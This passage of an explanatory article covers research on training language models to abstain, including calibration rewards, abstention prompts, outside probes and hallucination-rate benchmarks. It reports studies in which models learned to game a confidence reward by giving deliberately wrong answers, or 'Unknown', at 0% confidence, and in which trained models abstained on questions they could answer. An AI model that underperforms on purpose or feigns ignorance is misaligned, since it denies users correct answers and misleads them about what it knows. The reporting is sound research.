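Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They tracked 500 new questions that the model could nearly always answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The hard questions caused the collapse, since the median stayed at 100% in a control run where those questions did not contribute to the reward signal. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered more than 6,000 steps later, but still rarely answered some questions.

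The collapsed model abstained on nearly all of those 500 questions despite having the knowledge to answer them, so its refusals were not a reliable list of gaps in its knowledge.

Under this explanation, abstention should take over only if abstaining on every question earns more than answering every question. The results fit this, though they cover only two models. Before training, Granite would have earned about −0.06 points on average by answering every question. Abstention took over in the two settings where abstaining earned more than that (0 and 0.3 points), but not in the other two. Qwen3 would have earned 0.35 points by answering every question, more than abstaining earned in any setting, and abstention never took over.

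A common way of scaling rewards during training can also change the threshold unnoticed. Many programs sample a group of replies to each question, subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, which puts the threshold at 50% regardless of the penalty the developer chose.

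Che and colleagues propose to fix the collapse by leaving abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it earns points for both correctness and accurate confidence. The developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. On the same mixture of questions, the small model answered about 80% of those it could usually get right, up from 47%. The larger model reached 98%, with 94% accuracy, though again in a single run. A small probe on the activations supplied the confidence, so the experiment does not show that models can learn to state it accurately in words. The collapse may also be less common in practice, because the researchers chose their training questions so that answering everything would lose points.

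### Rewarding accurate confidence

A badly chosen reward for accurate confidence can train a model to give wrong answers on purpose. For example, a model might state confidence c and earn −(1 − c)² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. For any given answer, its expected reward is highest when c is its honest estimate of the chance that it is right. But the highest possible reward is 0, and the easiest way to get it every time is to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

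Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with this reward got 0.03% of easy maths problems right, compared with 95.4% when the researchers rewarded only correctness. Its confidence was calibrated because it gave its answers low confidence and nearly all of them were wrong.

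Adding a point for right answers removes the problem only if the point counts for enough. Let the reward be 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the model earns on average

p − kp(1 − p)

If k = 1, this equals p², which always rises with p, so the model gains by being right more often. If k = 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On a question the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt then scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence scores 0.

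The experiments largely followed the formula. Tan and colleagues trained the same model on questions about a set of texts after removing two of the texts at random. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, the model lost more than half of its right answers on hard questions but only about a sixth of those on easy ones. By the end of training with rewards like this, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. It had learned that trying to answer was not worthwhile, though a reader would take the reply as an admission of ignorance.

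Stating 80% confidence under the safe reward is like agreeing to answer in every penalty quiz with a threshold below 80% and to abstain in the others. Adding up the points from quizzes at every threshold t, each weighted by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the safe reward with k = 1. Training with this reward therefore prepares a model for all penalties at once, and the developer can choose one later.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

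Developers who can't retrain a model can instead tell it how its answers will be scored. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also requires a confidence score and lists five principles, such as always telling the truth. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, to see what answer it had withheld.

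The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and things. Coverage is the share of questions the model answered, and the error rate is the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Model | Plain question: coverage, error rate | With the full prompt: coverage, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% | 56%, 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100%, 44% | 71%, 32% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 96%, 68% | 45%, 52% |

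Merely allowing the models to answer "I don't know" had erratic effects. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell to 29%, and Llama answered 0.2%.

The full prompt helped, but the models did not answer according to its payoffs. These payoffs set a threshold of 70%, so at least 70% of the answers given should have been right, but fewer than half of Llama's were. Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raised the threshold from 70% to more than 99%, but the error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should always have abstained, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. The prompt seems to make models more cautious in general, to a degree that depends on how attractive it makes abstaining sound.

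The same study has a real example of the difference between ranking and calibration. Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with withholding GPT-5 mini's least confident answers, both at 56% coverage. Withholding gave a lower error rate, 32% against 36%. But the confidence scores were better calibrated with the full prompt, where they differed from the true accuracy by 10 points on average, compared with 17 points for withholding.

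### Deciding outside the model

The simplest way to make a system abstain without training the model to do so is to withhold low-confidence answers. The model always answers, a separate component estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the system shows the answer only if that estimate passes a threshold. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds.

To compare this with abstention training, researchers have to hold coverage fixed. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

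They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The outside estimate came from a probe on the model's activations, so it can use internal signals like those that separate known names from unknown ones. They applied this estimate both to the original model and to a version trained further only for accuracy. For each of three abstention-training methods, they measured coverage and set the threshold on the outside estimate to match it. The table gives average error rates among the questions answered.

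| Abstention-training method | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0 points for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL, the strongest of the three, beat the probe on the original model. Zhang and colleagues found that it chose which questions to decline about as well as a method that declines when the original model's repeated answers disagree in meaning. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the other method declined. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training can also achieve.

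The accuracy-trained model with a probe has a small and uneven advantage over TruthRL. It had lower error rates in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL, and most of its average advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B. The stronger argument for an outside threshold is that it gives more control over how often the model answers. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5 changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

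A probe also cannot detect errors that don't show up in the signals it reads. If a model is highly confident that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, that wrong answer will probably pass the outside threshold.

### Leading models on AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that gives credit for abstaining is AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 44 on a 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard from before the release of GPT-6.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced the questions that had become too easy, so older and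 newer scores may not be comparable.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guessed instead of abstaining when it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. The firm's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort was 50% in late October. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported benchmark results in which Gemini 4 Carbon was the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate.

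The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. If a model with a rate of 59% gets 60 of 100 questions right, it gives about 24 wrong answers and abstains 16 times, so about 29% of its 84 answers are wrong, not 59%. A second model that gets only 45 right but has a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers and abstains 53 times. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the first model scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but the second scores higher once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points.

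The hallucination rate does not measure calibration either. A perfectly calibrated model might have a 75% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 10% chance on each of 20 others. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it should answer the 80 and decline the 20. On average it would then get 60 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it did not get right. That is the same rate as Claude Opus 5.5's, even though this model made the right choice about when to answer.

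The rate can rise when a model improves. If the model with 24 wrong answers and 16 abstentions correctly answered one of the questions it had abstained on, its rate would rise from 24 in 40 (60%) to 24 in 39 (62%).

The hallucination rate can therefore be high for a very accurate model and low for a very inaccurate one. On the earlier leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a main score of 43. These figures imply about 24 wrong answers and 9 abstentions per 100 questions, or a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. The lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have abstained on almost every question it didn't answer correctly. Anyone choosing a model needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate, along with some idea of how much harm an error would do.

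### What an abstention reveals

Users can learn from a well-placed abstention which answer to distrust, but they learn much less about what the model lacks. If a model abstains when asked whether two drugs are safe together, its training data may not have included one of them, or the model may have information about both but lack a fact about how the liver breaks them down. It may also be able to answer correctly but have been trained to be cautious about medicine. In the study by Zong and colleagues, about a fifth of GPT-5 mini's best guesses after abstaining were right.

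Ravikumar separates "I don't know" from refusals that follow a policy. The distinction matters to a safety team trying to show that a model cannot help make a pathogen. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them, and a model trained to be polite may word its refusal as "I don't know".

Patterns across many questions can narrow down why a model abstains. If it declines most questions about one drug but answers similar questions about others, it may lack knowledge of that drug. A developer could test this by making it guess. Guesses no better than chance would support the explanation, while mostly correct guesses would show that the model had been declining questions it could usually answer.

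### Explanations given with a refusal

A refusal would be more useful if it accurately explained what was missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to give such explanations for questions that nobody could answer as written. One example gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good reply declines to answer and points out that y is undefined.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference. It lost a point for declining an answerable question. The table compares the trained model with other models on about 2,900 answerable and unanswerable test questions.

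| Model | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and correctly explained why |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Declining a question and identifying the gap are separate skills. Qwen2.5 7B declined almost half of the unanswerable questions but hardly ever gave the right reason. When Liang and colleagues trained their own model using only reinforcement learning, without the worked examples, it declined 65.1% of the questions but correctly explained only 8.5%.

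Even so, Qwen2.5 7B could identify what was missing more often than it did at first. Adding five sample questions to its prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the figure from 2.3% to 36.7%, while the share of questions it declined hardly changed.

Abstain-R1 also declined 20.4% of the answerable questions. About a fifth of its refusals on unanswerable questions came with a wrong explanation, and a user who trusted one would look for the wrong information.

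In all these cases, the question is missing information. Anyone can reread it and confirm that y is undefined, so the researchers could write reference explanations and reward the model for matching them. Nobody has a reference explanation when the information is missing from the model instead. A model that declines the question about two drugs might explain that it lacks data on how the liver processes one of them, but this explanation could be persuasive and false, like others that models give of themselves.

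A developer could test such an explanation by supplying what is supposedly missing. If the model answers correctly when given the data on the liver, but not when given an equally long passage about the drug's history, the explanation probably identified a real gap. The liver data must not contain the answer, and the developer should repeat the test on similar questions, since one success could be luck. The test works for missing facts that fit into a prompt, but it would be much harder to apply to a missing concept, because a model that lacks the concept may not be able to use a passage that explains it.
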